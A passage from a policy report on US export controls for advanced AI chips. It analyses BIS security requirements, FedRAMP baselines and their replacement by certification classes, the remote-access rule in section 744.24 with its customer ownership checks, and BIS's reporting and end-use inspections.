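Paragraph 15 covered AI-specific security. The company had to follow the National Security Agency's guide *Deploying AI Systems Securely* and the related security goals from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It also had to log how customers used the systems.

The most technical provisions protected the unpublished weights of advanced models. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it on any suitable chips without paying to train it. BIS therefore required the company to store such weights on devices that no other organisation used, and to limit how fast information could leave through each interface with access to them. If the permitted rate was high enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the interface had to be narrow and well defined, such as one that only accepted questions and returned answers.

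The six-month test is easy to work out:

time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ output rate

An interface that put out more than about 63,000 bytes a second could transmit a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, within six months (about 15.8 million seconds). That rate is about half a megabit a second, far slower than ordinary home broadband. A chatbot would reach it by answering about 200 people at once, if each received 80 tokens (word fragments) a second and a token took up four bytes. Nearly any commercial service would therefore have needed the narrow interface, which a chatbot has anyway. The provision would have had more effect on staff who work with the weights directly, since they usually have fast connections to the machines and broad permissions.

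### Responding to incidents

BIS covered incident response through the FedRAMP baseline, which includes a family of controls on the subject, and through IR-4(14), which added the security operations centre, rather than in a separate paragraph. If chips were stolen in transit or tampered with, the company had 30 days to tell BIS, which is a long time for goods small enough to move by van.

The supplement set no specific deadline for reporting a theft from the data hall itself. The company had to notify BIS if it stopped meeting any requirement, and missing chips would have shown up in its twice-yearly count. A shorter deadline covering both places would have added almost no burden for honest operators.

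### Why three paragraphs had an extra year

Companies had 120 days from publication to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but 365 days for paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, which covered baseline security, AI-specific security and staff vetting. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gave both periods but no reason for them. The security and vetting duties probably had a later deadline because they were the slowest to meet. Rebuilding a wall, recruiting guards or booking an assessor takes months, while a company can sign a promise about end uses quickly.

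BIS let applicants go ahead before the security work was done. According to the text in AGORA, the owner of the chips had to certify that it would follow the three paragraphs on or before 15 January 2026. A company approved in the spring of 2025 could therefore have filled a hall with chips months before anyone had to attest that it was secure. This left a gap in protection, though BIS might reasonably have preferred that to freezing sales for a year.

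The extra time also ran from the rule's publication, not from each approval, so an applicant approved in December 2025 would have had a few weeks of it left.

The same three paragraphs also applied to some companies without trusted status. A company from a close partner country could have used a licence exception to send controlled model weights to its own facilities elsewhere, but only if the facility storing the weights met paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. BIS was thus treating these paragraphs as a general standard for keeping an advanced model safe abroad.

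### How FedRAMP High works

The NIST catalogue contains well over a thousand controls and sub-controls, and nobody applies all of them. FedRAMP chose a set for each of its levels according to how much harm a breach would do. The baselines it published in 2023 had 410 controls for the High level and 156 for the Low level.

Many controls contain blanks, which let one catalogue serve very different organisations. Control CM-11, for example, requires an organisation to set a policy on what software users may install, enforce it and monitor compliance at a frequency of its choosing. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* sets that frequency to "continuously". It also requires multi-factor login that resists phishing, which excludes codes sent by text message. A company that follows the catalogue but not FedRAMP's additions will fail its assessment.

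An independent assessor checks the result. The assessor first writes a plan that lists the controls to test, the methods and the people involved, and the official responsible for approving the system signs off on it. The assessor then reads documents, interviews staff and tests the systems to check whether each control works as intended. For example, a door policy may look sound, but badge records may show that a former employee entered last week. A specialist team will usually also try to break in. The assessor then reports the weaknesses found, and under FedRAMP, government officials decide whether they can accept them.

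Supplement no. 10 required the data centre to obtain a yearly attestation, rather than a FedRAMP certification, from a FedRAMP-recognised assessor that had already taken a cloud provider through FedRAMP High. This made the standard usable abroad, since a data centre in Qatar has no reason to seek approval to hold US government data. But BIS did not specify how many open problems a data centre could have and still receive an attestation. Large systems almost always have some, and FedRAMP customers accept them on a schedule for repairs. It was therefore unclear whether an assessor could certify plain "compliance" while problems remained open.

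"Continuous monitoring", another FedRAMP term, means that the company keeps checking its controls between the yearly assessments. Under control CA-7, the company picks measurements, such as how many servers lack the latest security update, collects them at set intervals, analyses them, fixes the problems they reveal and reports the results. FedRAMP has recently tightened this part, announcing that from 7 December 2026 every certified service must follow its rules on finding, evaluating and reporting vulnerabilities, with a grace period for the change.

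### The move from levels to classes

On 24 June 2026 FedRAMP (2026) launched its Consolidated Rules, which sort cloud services into Certification Classes A to D and refer to the old levels as "historical". Class A is an entry class for services that have recently passed certain other security reviews. The control list for Class B opens with the same controls as the old Low baseline, so Class D, the top class, presumably succeeds High.

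Companies can reach the upper classes through either of two certifications. "Rev5" keeps the NIST control lists, while "20x" relies on what FedRAMP calls key security indicators, which automated checks confirm repeatedly. Under 20x, a Class D service must have at least four automated checks for each indicator, compared with two for Class C. It must also keep 18 months of past measurements, although a new service can start without them if it has the means to collect them. Both certifications require an independent assessment no more than three months old when the company applies. The company can have an older assessment updated if it is no more than nine months old.

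The Rev5 rules become compulsory for new applicants on 1 January 2027. Services already certified must comply by their first independent assessment that starts after that date, so both sets of labels will be in use for much of 2027.

The term "FedRAMP High" is now ambiguous in regulations, licences and contracts that use it. It could mean the 410 controls of 2023, in which case assessors would test data centres against a baseline that FedRAMP has retired. If it means Class D, it is unclear whether a 20x certification counts, because supplement no. 10 called for compliance with the NIST catalogue and the 20x method is based on something else. Controls that keep their codes can also change in substance. For example, FedRAMP used to require staff to review security logs at least weekly, but it now handles log review under its vulnerability rules.

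The condition on assessors would also become outdated. BIS wanted firms that had completed a certification of a "FedRAMP-high" provider. A firm that enters the business in 2028 could assess Class D services for a decade without meeting the condition as worded.

A drafter can easily avoid all this by naming the edition, or by adding "or its successor" and saying who decides what the successor is. BIS did neither in January 2025, when FedRAMP's levels had been stable for years and there was little sign that they would disappear. Because of the repeal, BIS no longer has to correct the text, but the problem will return if someone copies it.

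### Looser plans in 2024, private terms in the UAE

Three months before supplement no. 10, BIS had asked about much the same subjects far less precisely. In its Federal Register (2024) notice, it told applicants to include a cybersecurity plan with "compliance with relevant NIST standards", without saying which ones were relevant. Round-the-clock monitoring appeared only as an example of what a company might describe. A cloud provider also had to explain its standard configuration and how it managed its tenants' logins. BIS would then put whatever conditions it wanted in the approval letter.

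A small company could have done better under this approach. It might have proposed a locked cage inside a larger building, cameras and a remote alarm service, and officials could have accepted that for 500 chips while demanding guards for 50,000. However, the company would have learned whether its plan was good enough only after paying someone to write it. Supplement no. 10 specified what a company had to budget for, but it made no allowance for size, so paragraph 14 would have applied in full to 500 chips.

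Even less is public about the UAE, where the approved-entity list came without a security standard. In its July 2026 announcement, BIS said the UAE had reaffirmed its investment commitments, including a promise to match investment with spending on AI infrastructure in the United States. When the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 equivalent to up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips in November 2025, it said strict security and reporting conditions applied but did not publish them. US law generally keeps the details of individual licences confidential.

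G42's data centres may well be more secure than supplement no. 10 would have made them, but outsiders can't tell. It is reasonable to keep details such as guard rotas private, because publishing them would help intruders, but that isn't a reason to withhold the name of the standard.

### Two duties at a 20-person company

Suppose a company with 20 employees rents out 2,000 chips from one leased building. Most of the staff are engineers, and three of them administer the systems. Two of the duties in supplement no. 10 show how the list would have affected such a company.

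**Round-the-clock monitoring.** The company first has to decide which entrances need a guard under PE-3(3), and it would be wise to lock all but one. It then writes instructions for the guard on checking badges, admitting visitors, handling deliveries and raising the alarm. The post has to be staffed around the clock, which is 8,760 hours a year. A full-time employee works roughly 1,750 hours a year after holidays, sickness and training, so each guarded entrance needs about five people.

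The company also has to secure the perimeter, for which BIS offered a choice between a roving patrol and sensors. The door guard can't patrol while controlling the entrance, so a patrol requires another five people. Sensors require someone to monitor the alarm, which the door guard can do, and someone else who can reach the site within 15 minutes at any hour. In practice, the company needs a contract with a local security firm and regular drills to check that the firm can arrive in time.

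The data centre also needs a security operations centre. Its staff collect records from the servers, the network and the badge readers, investigate anything unusual and call an engineer if it is serious. NIST does not set the operations centre's hours, but attacks can happen at any time and an assessor would surely ask about night cover. Keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes five more people.

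If the company handled all its security itself, including a patrol, it would need 15 new staff and would have three people working on security for every four running the business. A sensible company would instead hire contract guards, install sensors and pay an outside firm to monitor its systems at night. It would still need one employee to manage the contractors and keep records for the yearly assessment, and its three administrators would each be on call one week in three. The outside firm's staff would also need vetting, because they would see sensitive logs.

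Many commercial data centres already have 24-hour guards. A company that rents space in one can share them with the other tenants, provided the landlord lets an assessor in.

**Personnel screening.** Paragraph 18 required a vetting plan for everyone with access to the building or its systems. This group is much larger than the company's own staff because it includes guards, cleaners, electricians, cooling technicians, the landlord's staff, and support engineers who log in from another country. The plan for a company of 20 could easily cover 60 people.

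People who enter without an escort need the full check. The company has to:

- confirm the person's identity and compare the name with US sanctions lists;
- obtain an employment history and verify it with past employers;
- exclude anyone who has worked for a government, military or intelligence service in Macau or a D:5 country, or for an organisation on the US lists;
- look further into anyone who has worked for a company with headquarters in one of those places, to see whether they still have ties or obligations to it;
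- record the decision, and repeat the check as the lists change.

At four hours per person, 60 people would take one employee about six weeks initially, and part of every week after that. The company could reduce the number by escorting occasional visitors, but an engineer would then have to spend the day accompanying an electrician, for example.

The exclusion would have applied to people whom BIS may not have had in mind. It is based on past employers, which is fairer than using nationality, but D:5 includes Russia and Lebanon as well as China. Read literally, it could rule out a Russian programmer who emigrated after a year as a conscript, or a Lebanese engineer who once taught at a state school. Gulf technology companies employ many Lebanese engineers. BIS wrote that such people "should be excluded", and a nervous company would have treated that as a requirement.

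The insider-threat programme, for which BIS pointed to a CISA guide, is probably the hardest task for a company this small. Good practice is to separate the people who run a system from the people who check the records of what they did. When three administrators fill in for each other, any of them can usually alter the records. The company could send copies of its logs to an outside firm, where the administrators cannot reach them, which works well and takes little time. It also has to assign someone to notice when a colleague behaves oddly, which is difficult in an office of 20 people because that person will be the colleague's friend.

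### Does a government cloud standard suit rented chips?

FedRAMP wrote its baselines for cloud services that handle US government information. Much of the AI chip business works differently. In a "bare-metal" rental, the customer gets whole servers and installs its own operating system, and the operator supplies little beyond the building, power, network and working hardware.

Much of the High baseline then applies to machines that the operator does not control. The operator can't approve the programs that run on them or review the logs inside them, and it may be unable to tell whether a customer is fine-tuning a model, although paragraph 15 would have required it to log that. It could demand the right to inspect the machines, but customers often choose bare metal because nobody else can see their work.

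Under FedRAMP, a cloud provider lists the controls that it leaves to the customer, and the customer is a government agency with its own security duties under the same catalogue of controls. A start-up that rents a cluster has no such duties. BIS would have taken written assurances from other firms involved in running the data centre, but these probably did not cover ordinary customers, who come and go.

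The High baseline also includes an alternate site at a safe distance from the main one, and deadlines for restoring the system, because government agencies need their services to stay up. These requirements have little to do with export control. An outage at a rented cluster delays the customer's training run but doesn't divert chips to a foreign army. For a company with one building, an alternate site could be among the most burdensome items in the baseline.

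Some FedRAMP requirements assume an American setting. Providers must mark the accounts of "foreign nationals", a term whose meaning is unclear for a data centre in Doha. Assessment results must also go to FedRAMP and to agency customers, which a private cluster abroad doesn't have. A sensible assessor would work around both problems.

The baseline also does little to prevent what most worries BIS. It protects a system from outsiders and disloyal staff, on the assumption that the company running it is honest. A company could pass all 410 controls and still rent its chips to a Chinese military contractor. BIS knew this and addressed it through the supplement's other paragraphs and customer checks.

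A fair argument for the choice is that a known standard is easier to audit than a new one. NIST publishes a test procedure for each control, and assessment firms have years of practice with them. Coalfire alone says it has assessed 114 products on FedRAMP's marketplace. Two assessors who visit the same data centre should reach broadly similar findings, and BIS would not have to train its own inspectors. A new standard for AI clusters might fit better on paper, but people would probably spend the first few years arguing over what it meant. Bare metal also fits one of the supplement's requirements better than a shared cloud does, because a customer with whole machines to itself already keeps its model weights on dedicated devices.

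This reply justifies using the NIST catalogue, but it defends the entire High baseline less convincingly. BIS could have selected the controls that guard against theft, tampering and misuse, left out those that keep a service running through a flood, and specified which controls the operator is responsible for when customers run their own software. Assessors could still have used the same test procedures. The large cloud companies would have been no worse off, because a provider that already meets High would meet any selection from it.

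## Checking customers and controlling remote use

A company in Shenzhen can train a model on chips in Finland by sending its data over an encrypted connection, running its software on rented servers and downloading the result. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which takes a little over two hours to download over a one-gigabit line. A later inspection of the hardware would not reveal this use, because every chip would still be in its rack with the right serial number.

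Guards, tamper sensors and chip counts do not stop customers from misusing rented chips remotely, because no chips are stolen. The company renting out the chips is in the best position to notice the misuse, but only if it knows who its customers are.

### BIS's earlier view of cloud access

BIS's view that rented computing power was not an export began with a January 2009 advisory opinion on grid and cloud computing, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS similarly held that a company could let foreigners use a program on its US server without exporting it, so long as they could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

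That was a defensible reading of rules about shipments, and it probably did little harm until the chip controls of October 2022 gave Chinese companies a reason to rent computing power abroad.

Wiley reads the November 2026 rule as narrowing the old position. BIS controlled the chips rather than the rental itself. A supplier now needs a licence to send chips to certain data centres. A data centre may also need one to put chips it already has to a new use, because under the EAR a new use can count as an in-country transfer even if the chips stay where they are.

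### How section 744.24 works

The new control, in section 744.24 of the EAR, covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers of advanced chips and the computers that contain them, along with related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, which also comes under code 3A090. Many US controls do not apply to foreign-made products that contain only a small share of US parts. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS made no such exception here, so a controlled chip remains covered when it is built into a Taiwanese server.

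The supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to "D:5 customers". These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer it from a supplier's wilful avoidance of the facts. BIS will decide applications case by case, with no presumption of refusal.

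The test depends on what the data centre provides, regardless of which customer gets which chip. Suppose a dealer in Prague sells 100 H100s to a Finnish data centre for a Finnish bank to use, and the data centre already rents 1,000 H100s to a company in Beijing. If the dealer knows about that rental, it needs a licence for the bank's 100 chips. Suppliers could therefore hesitate over every order from an operator with one large Chinese customer.

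The control also applies to chips that were delivered lawfully. If a data centre starts serving D:5 customers above the threshold a year after delivery, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to someone who took no part in the original sale. An operator can also come under the control without signing a new contract. If a Chinese group buys a Singapore start-up that rents 1,000 H100s from the operator, the start-up becomes a D:5 customer on the day of the purchase.

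The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software an online shop uses to choose which products to show a visitor, because it judged that they do not pose the same national security threat. That seems fair for recommenders, but the same chips can train a language model when they are not running one. An operator that rents out bare-metal servers has to rely largely on the customer's contractual promise not to use them that way.

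Data centres that already served D:5 customers above the threshold before publication have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence. Those that continue serving these customers without one "face future export restrictions". A separate 30-day allowance covers some shipments that were already on their way.

The rule's exclusion for companies with US headquarters applies only to the licence requirement for Malaysia, Brazil and the other three added countries, so an American cloud company with a data centre abroad still has to check its Chinese customers. Data centres in the United States seem to fall outside section 744.24 altogether, because their chips are never exported, and BIS described the control as one on overseas data centres.

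### What counts towards 12,000,000 TPP

The threshold applies to capacity, regardless of how long the customer uses it. On the natural reading, a Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold, while one that rents 800 for a week exceeds it, even though the first does about 45 times as much computing.

The number of chips depends on the model and is roughly 760 for the H100 (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). NVIDIA rates each graphics processor in its newer GB300 systems at about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, excluding the extra speed for sparse calculations. Multiplying by four bits gives a TPP of 60,000. The 8-bit rate would give only about 40,000, but the higher figure counts. For comparison, the table includes the limit that the Bureau of Industry and Security set in January 2026 for chips it would consider for sale to China case by case. These chips include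 NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips in 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| A chip at the January 2026 limit for China | 21,000 | about 570 |
| NVIDIA GB300 (each graphics processor) | 60,000 | 200 |

NVIDIA sells the GB300 in racks of 72, so three full racks are already over the line.

Only the TPP that a data centre provides to D:5 customers counts towards the threshold. An operator with 20,000 H100s that rents 500 of them to Chinese companies stays below it, and one whose entire stock comes to less than 12,000,000 TPP cannot cross it alone. Many small operators with older chips are in that position, but fewer will be as they replace those chips.

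It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all of them together. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to access for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in another. Under the first reading, an operator could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies, while under the second, two such rentals would exceed the threshold. The word "aggregate" before TPP suggests the second reading, and a cautious operator will count all its customers together.

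BIS also counts "linked data centres" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a company rents out 300 H100s to D:5 customers at each of three sites. Each site provides about 4,700,000 TPP, well below the threshold, but if the sites are linked, the total is about 14,200,000 and the company needs a licence for further chips. A company that only keeps backup copies at a second site probably has not linked the two, since it does not balance workloads between them. But most cloud companies build their networks so that customers need not care which site does the work, and they will find it hard to argue that their sites are separate.

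### Tracing a company to its ultimate parent

Under the ultimate-parent test for physical sales, a supplier needs a licence to sell advanced chips to the German subsidiary of a Chinese group even if the chips stay in Germany. BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 only confirmed this, so a supplier that sold to such a subsidiary in 2024 can't safely argue that the requirement began with the guidance.

A supplier now needs a licence to sell the same subsidiary even one chip, but a German data centre can rent it up to 12,000,000 TPP before section 744.24 applies. The limits still differ by some 760 chips, although the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to bring remote access into line with physical shipment.

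The test depends on where companies have their headquarters, not on anyone's nationality, so a company in Paris is not a D:5 customer merely because a Chinese citizen owns and runs it. However, BIS expects "robust due diligence" into any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in a D:5 country or Macau. An operator should therefore find out about a Shanghai fund's 10 per cent stake in its customer, even though the stake alone would not normally create a licence requirement.

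Some companies founded in China have moved their headquarters to Singapore, so a registered address there proves little about who controls a company. An operator can learn more by asking where the senior executives work, where the board meets and whether a company in China still controls the shares.

The operator may soon also have to apply a percentage test to customers' ownership. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extends the restrictions on organisations on the Entity List to any company in which they own at least 50 per cent, directly or indirectly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) specified that their stakes are added together, so the restrictions would apply to a customer owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by another. BIS suspended the rule after six weeks. The suspension was due to end in November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension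 of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the date to 10 January 2027.

The two tests can produce different results for the same company. A customer wholly owned by one unlisted Chinese group passes the Affiliates Rule test but fails the ultimate-parent test. If two unrelated, unlisted Chinese groups instead hold 30 and 25 per cent of a customer, the Affiliates Rule would not apply, and the customer may not have an ultimate parent in China either, since neither group controls it alone.

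### Checking a reseller

Suppose a Finnish operator owns 3,000 H100s and rents 200 of them to a company in Hong Kong, which US export controls treat as part of China. A reseller in Singapore that describes itself as "Singaporean-owned" asks to rent another 600 for a year, which it plans to rent to its own clients.

The order comes to about 9,500,000 TPP, which is under the threshold. But the Hong Kong company already accounts for about 3,200,000, so if the reseller is a D:5 customer, the total will be about 12,600,000 and the operator will have room for about 560 H100s, not 600. The operator therefore has to find out who owns the reseller before it can accept the order.

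The operator asks for an extract from the Singapore company register, a list of directors and an ownership chart signed by one of them. The extract shows a single shareholder, a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, so the operator asks for a certified copy of that company's own register of shareholders. This shows that the reseller's description of itself is true only of the 40 per cent of shares held by its founder, a Singaporean. A Hong Kong company holds the other 60 per cent. The operator then requests that company's papers, which lead to a software group in Shenzhen.

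The operator traces ownership up to a company that no other company controls. It also needs to know who the reseller's clients are, because section 744.24 covers indirect access. For each large client, it asks for the same ownership papers, a description of the work and a list of the people who will have administrator logins. A reseller may refuse to name its clients for fear that the operator will approach them directly. A confidentiality agreement can sometimes resolve this, as can an outside lawyer who checks the list and reports only the result.

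**Databases.** The US government's Consolidated Screening List is free and combines the main lists of restricted parties. The operator should search it for every company, director and major owner it has found, using Chinese characters where it has them, because one romanised name can match hundreds of people. The Singapore and Hong Kong registers sell company records to anyone. The British Virgin Islands does not publish companies' owners, so the operator depends on the certified copy and should confirm with the agent who certified it that it is real. Commercial databases save time by combining ownership records from many countries, but a small operator may not want to pay for a subscription to check three customers a year.

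If neither this reseller nor its Shenzhen parent is on any of the lists, searching them will not expose the problem, which appears only in the ownership papers.

**Warning signs.** Some facts do not prove anything but should make the operator ask more questions:

- the reseller is a few months old and has no website, staff or earlier customers;
- a company that appears nowhere in the papers pays the deposit;
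- the order falls just below the threshold, or the reseller splits it in two after hearing that a threshold exists;
- the people who log in work at night in Singapore's time zone, or connect only through services that hide their location;
- the reseller will not say what its clients plan to run.

When BIS published the Affiliates Rule, it also treated "significant minority ownership" by a listed party, or shared leadership with one, as a red flag that called for more checks, according to Kharon, a company that sells compliance data.

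Once the papers link the reseller to Shenzhen, it is a D:5 customer, and a cautious operator counts all 600 chips even if some of the reseller's clients are Danish. The operator can offer 550 chips, apply for a licence, or decline the order. It should certainly refuse if a document proves to be forged, if a client is on the Entity List or works for a D:5 military, or if the reseller resubmits the same order under another company's name.

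If the reseller never produces the Hong Kong papers, the Affiliates Rule is a sensible model, even while it is suspended. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* explains that an exporter who knows of a listed owner but cannot determine the size of its stake must resolve the red flag or get a licence before going ahead. An operator can apply the same principle more easily under section 744.24 by treating every customer whose ownership is unproven as a D:5 customer and keeping the total for the whole group below 12,000,000 TPP. It will lose some honest business, but it won't have to defend a conclusion about ownership based on a Caribbean company register.

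The record of each customer check should show who made it and when, which registers and lists they searched, what they found, how they dealt with each warning sign, and why they decided as they did. It should also include the running total of TPP for D:5 customers on the day of the decision. The EAR generally require companies to keep records for five years. This record matters more than most paperwork because the legal test is what the company knew, and a dated file is the best evidence of that.

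To keep the results of this check accurate, the contract should bar the reseller from passing capacity to new clients without the operator's consent and require it to report any change of ownership. It should also let the operator suspend the service immediately if the reseller passes on capacity without consent or changes owners. The operator repeats the search at each renewal, or sooner if it learns that someone has bought the reseller.

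The operator's suppliers will also ask about all this. The dealer selling it the next batch of servers needs to know whether the total is above the threshold, and will probably want a signed statement. The dealer relies on the operator, which relies on the reseller, and each has a clear view only of its own direct customers.

### The government's reasons and the objections

BIS justifies the control largely by citing the military and intelligence uses of advanced models, as it does for the chip controls in general. It also called the control "a logical extension" of the rule on physical sales. If the United States has good reason to stop a Chinese company from buying 5,000 chips, it is hard to see why the company should be free to rent the same chips in Johor.

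The size of the threshold fits this aim reasonably well. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, a realistic rate for training, 760 H100s perform a little under 10²⁵ operations in a year. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A customer just below the threshold could therefore train a serious model, but too slowly to keep up with the leading companies. It could do a good deal more by renting 700 chips from each of five unrelated operators, since each rental would be below the threshold and no operator would know about the others.

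The government, or at least the press, also had in mind the recent case of Megaspeed, which the Commerce Department put on the Entity List the same month. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cited reports that the company's deals with NVIDIA came to $12 billion. If some of those chips reached China, that was smuggling, which was already illegal, so the case is a better argument for checking who customers are than for limiting rentals.

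Companies have three main complaints, and the one about aggregation is the easiest to fix. Morrison Foerster singled out the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites as subjects companies should comment on. The problem can also arise within a single building, because several operators often rent space in one and BIS sets the threshold by data centre. If five of them each rent 300 H100s to Chinese customers, someone could argue that the building provides 1,500, although no operator is entitled to see the others' customer lists. It is also unclear how to count a Chinese company that never rents a chip but sends questions to a model running on shared chips. A page of worked examples from BIS would settle most of these questions.

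BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Companies may wait longer than usual for answers to their questions, because the officials who respond will be interpreting a rule they did not write.

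The complaint about ownership data is harder to meet. When BIS published the Affiliates Rule, it acknowledged "opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate ownership data", as quoted by Kharon. Large cloud companies employ full-time staff to trace owners, while an operator with 20 staff relies on an engineer with a search engine. The knowledge test gives the small operator some protection, since a company that asks sensible questions and is deceived by a good forgery has not avoided the facts. But BIS demands "robust" due diligence without defining it, so a small operator will learn whether its checks were sufficient only when it is investigated. BIS could help by stating which documents are sufficient for a customer with no warning signs.

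The strongest objection concerns services that began before the rule. For 17 years operators could cite BIS's own opinion on cloud access. BIS has now also made claims, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable", about the legal status of earlier deployments that served Chinese customers. Such a claim might rest on the older control, which BIS describes as requiring a licence to export chips "for" a company with a Chinese parent. If a Malaysian operator bought 2,000 chips to serve a single Chinese client, BIS could argue that the chips were for that client from the start, whoever owned them.

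By 17 February, an operator in this position must either apply for a licence or cut the service to below the threshold. Applying means giving BIS a full description of a service that BIS may consider to have been unlawful, while cutting the service may break a contract with the customer. It would be fairer for BIS to promise not to use an application as evidence about past conduct, at least where the operator had relied on the published opinions.

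BIS did not consult anyone before the rule took effect. According to Johnson, it used the Export Control Reform Act to skip the usual notice and comment. The practical argument for acting quickly was that a long warning would have given Chinese companies time to rent as much as they could and suppliers time to ship the chips. Without earlier consultation, operators can raise these problems only now. Comments close on 19 January 2027, 29 days before the deadline for existing services, so most operators will have to decide based on the current text.

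## Reports, inspections and independent testing

A data centre normally keeps its records of customer checks in its own office. Holders of Data Center VEU status also had to report to BIS twice a year on what equipment they had and who was using it, and officials could ask to inspect the site.

A report contains only what the company writes in it, so officials can use it to detect a problem only if they compare it with other evidence, such as a supplier's shipping records or the servers themselves. Those comparisons require staff, and BIS is short-staffed.

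### A year under the October 2024 rules

The October 2024 rules in the Federal Register would have given the Qatari cloud company roughly this calendar:

- Before the first delivery: the company certifies to its supplier how it will use the items and that it will follow the VEU rules. The two also agree in writing when the supplier will send shipment notices.
- For each shipment, or for several together: the supplier sends a written notice that lists the items and their export codes and states that they come under VEU status. The company records when they arrived and who received them.
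- 15 July: the company reports to BIS on January to June.
- 15 January: it reports on July to December.
- Whenever BIS asks: the company opens its records, which can mean a visit to the site.

Each half-yearly report covers the current inventory, when it was received and by whom, how the company is using its computing power, and who its current customers are and what each one does. The company must send the report within 15 days of the end of the period, which is tight if staff have to check several thousand chips in person. BIS asked for nothing comparable from General VEU holders.

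BIS also gets information from sellers. Exporters in the United States file shipment details electronically before the goods leave. A reexporter, such as a server dealer in Singapore, had to report to BIS on the same two dates as the data centre. Its report gave the name and address of each validated end user it supplied, and the destination, quantity, value and export codes of the goods. If the dealer reported 5,000 chips and the Qatari company listed 4,600, officials could ask about the other 400. In its explanation of the rule, BIS also asked for the names of any intermediaries who handled the goods on the way, but it left this out of the regulation itself. It should have required the names there too, since smugglers often work through intermediaries.

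The reports show much less about what happens to chips after delivery. A company that bought 5,000 chips and secretly sold 400 can keep reporting 5,000, and its figures will still match the dealer's.

The account of how the company uses its computing power is even harder to check. BIS set no unit or level of detail and asked for the information only "as appropriate", so one company might list chip-hours for each customer while another wrote a paragraph about cloud services. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that regulators in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have likewise relied on developers' own figures for large training runs, with no independent technical way to check them.

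Suppliers must keep the certifications and all other VEU records for the usual five years, and both suppliers and recipients must keep the shipment notices. The period starts with the export, or with any later reexport the company knows about. Stored records don't detect diversion on their own, but investigators can use them to find out who signed for a shipment that was later diverted.

In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS kept the twice-yearly count, alongside the yearly security attestation and the advance notices from Universal holders, and relied on it more heavily to enforce the new caps. The count did not match the schedule of the National VEU ceilings, which rose every quarter until 2027. A company that exceeded its ceiling in January might not have had to report the figures until summer.

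### Who carries out the inspections

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls its visits to foreign buyers end-use checks. An officer may visit before BIS grants a licence, to confirm that the buyer is genuine, or after shipment, to check that the goods arrived and that the buyer is using them as promised. In fiscal year 2025 BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, only 54 of them before shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Export control officers at US embassies and consulates did about 88 per cent of the checks.

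Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad and wanted 65 (*FY27 BIS Budget*). He also asked to expand the whole enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669, because its resources were "spread too thin". According to the findings of a House bill, reproduced on congress.wiki, only 11 export control officers were stationed in foreign regions as of 2025. Either BIS has more than doubled its presence abroad since then or the two figures cover different jobs. Twenty-five officers would have averaged about 65 checks each in 2025, while 11 would have averaged nearly 150, often in several countries.

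These checks cover everything BIS controls, including machine tools and firearms. Where BIS has no officer, other Commerce Department staff sometimes do the checks. In a review of firearms exports, GAO found that these staff worked without guidance from BIS, so BIS could not be confident that they were qualified or impartial.

BIS has also failed to finish some of the checks it approved. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined all 642 post-shipment checks that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong over five fiscal years, and found 99 still open long after they should have closed. Officers had never carried out 23 of them. Most of the other 76 had taken place, but nobody had rated the results and sent them to a supervisor, and half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, staff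 had not added a Chinese company to the watch list after a bad or inconclusive result. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because their case system can't send reminders.

BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations but objected to their conclusion that it had not taken adequate action, since end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. It had a fair point that the conclusion was too broad. In fiscal year 2024 BIS selected about one in 10,000 exports to China and Hong Kong for a check, but the auditors counted all exports, presumably including many goods not worth inspecting, so the share for sensitive goods must be higher. The unfinished checks are more worrying, because BIS had itself chosen those shipments for a visit.

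Whether BIS can keep its promise to inspect trusted data centres depends largely on how many there are. With ten, the number of applications it expected in 2024, visiting each twice a year would add about 1 per cent to its current total of inspections. With 500, visiting each once a year would equal more than a quarter of that total, and a data centre probably takes longer to inspect than a crate of machine parts.

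An inspector doesn't have to count every chip. If a share *m* of the listed chips is missing and the inspector looks for *n* chips chosen at random from the list, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

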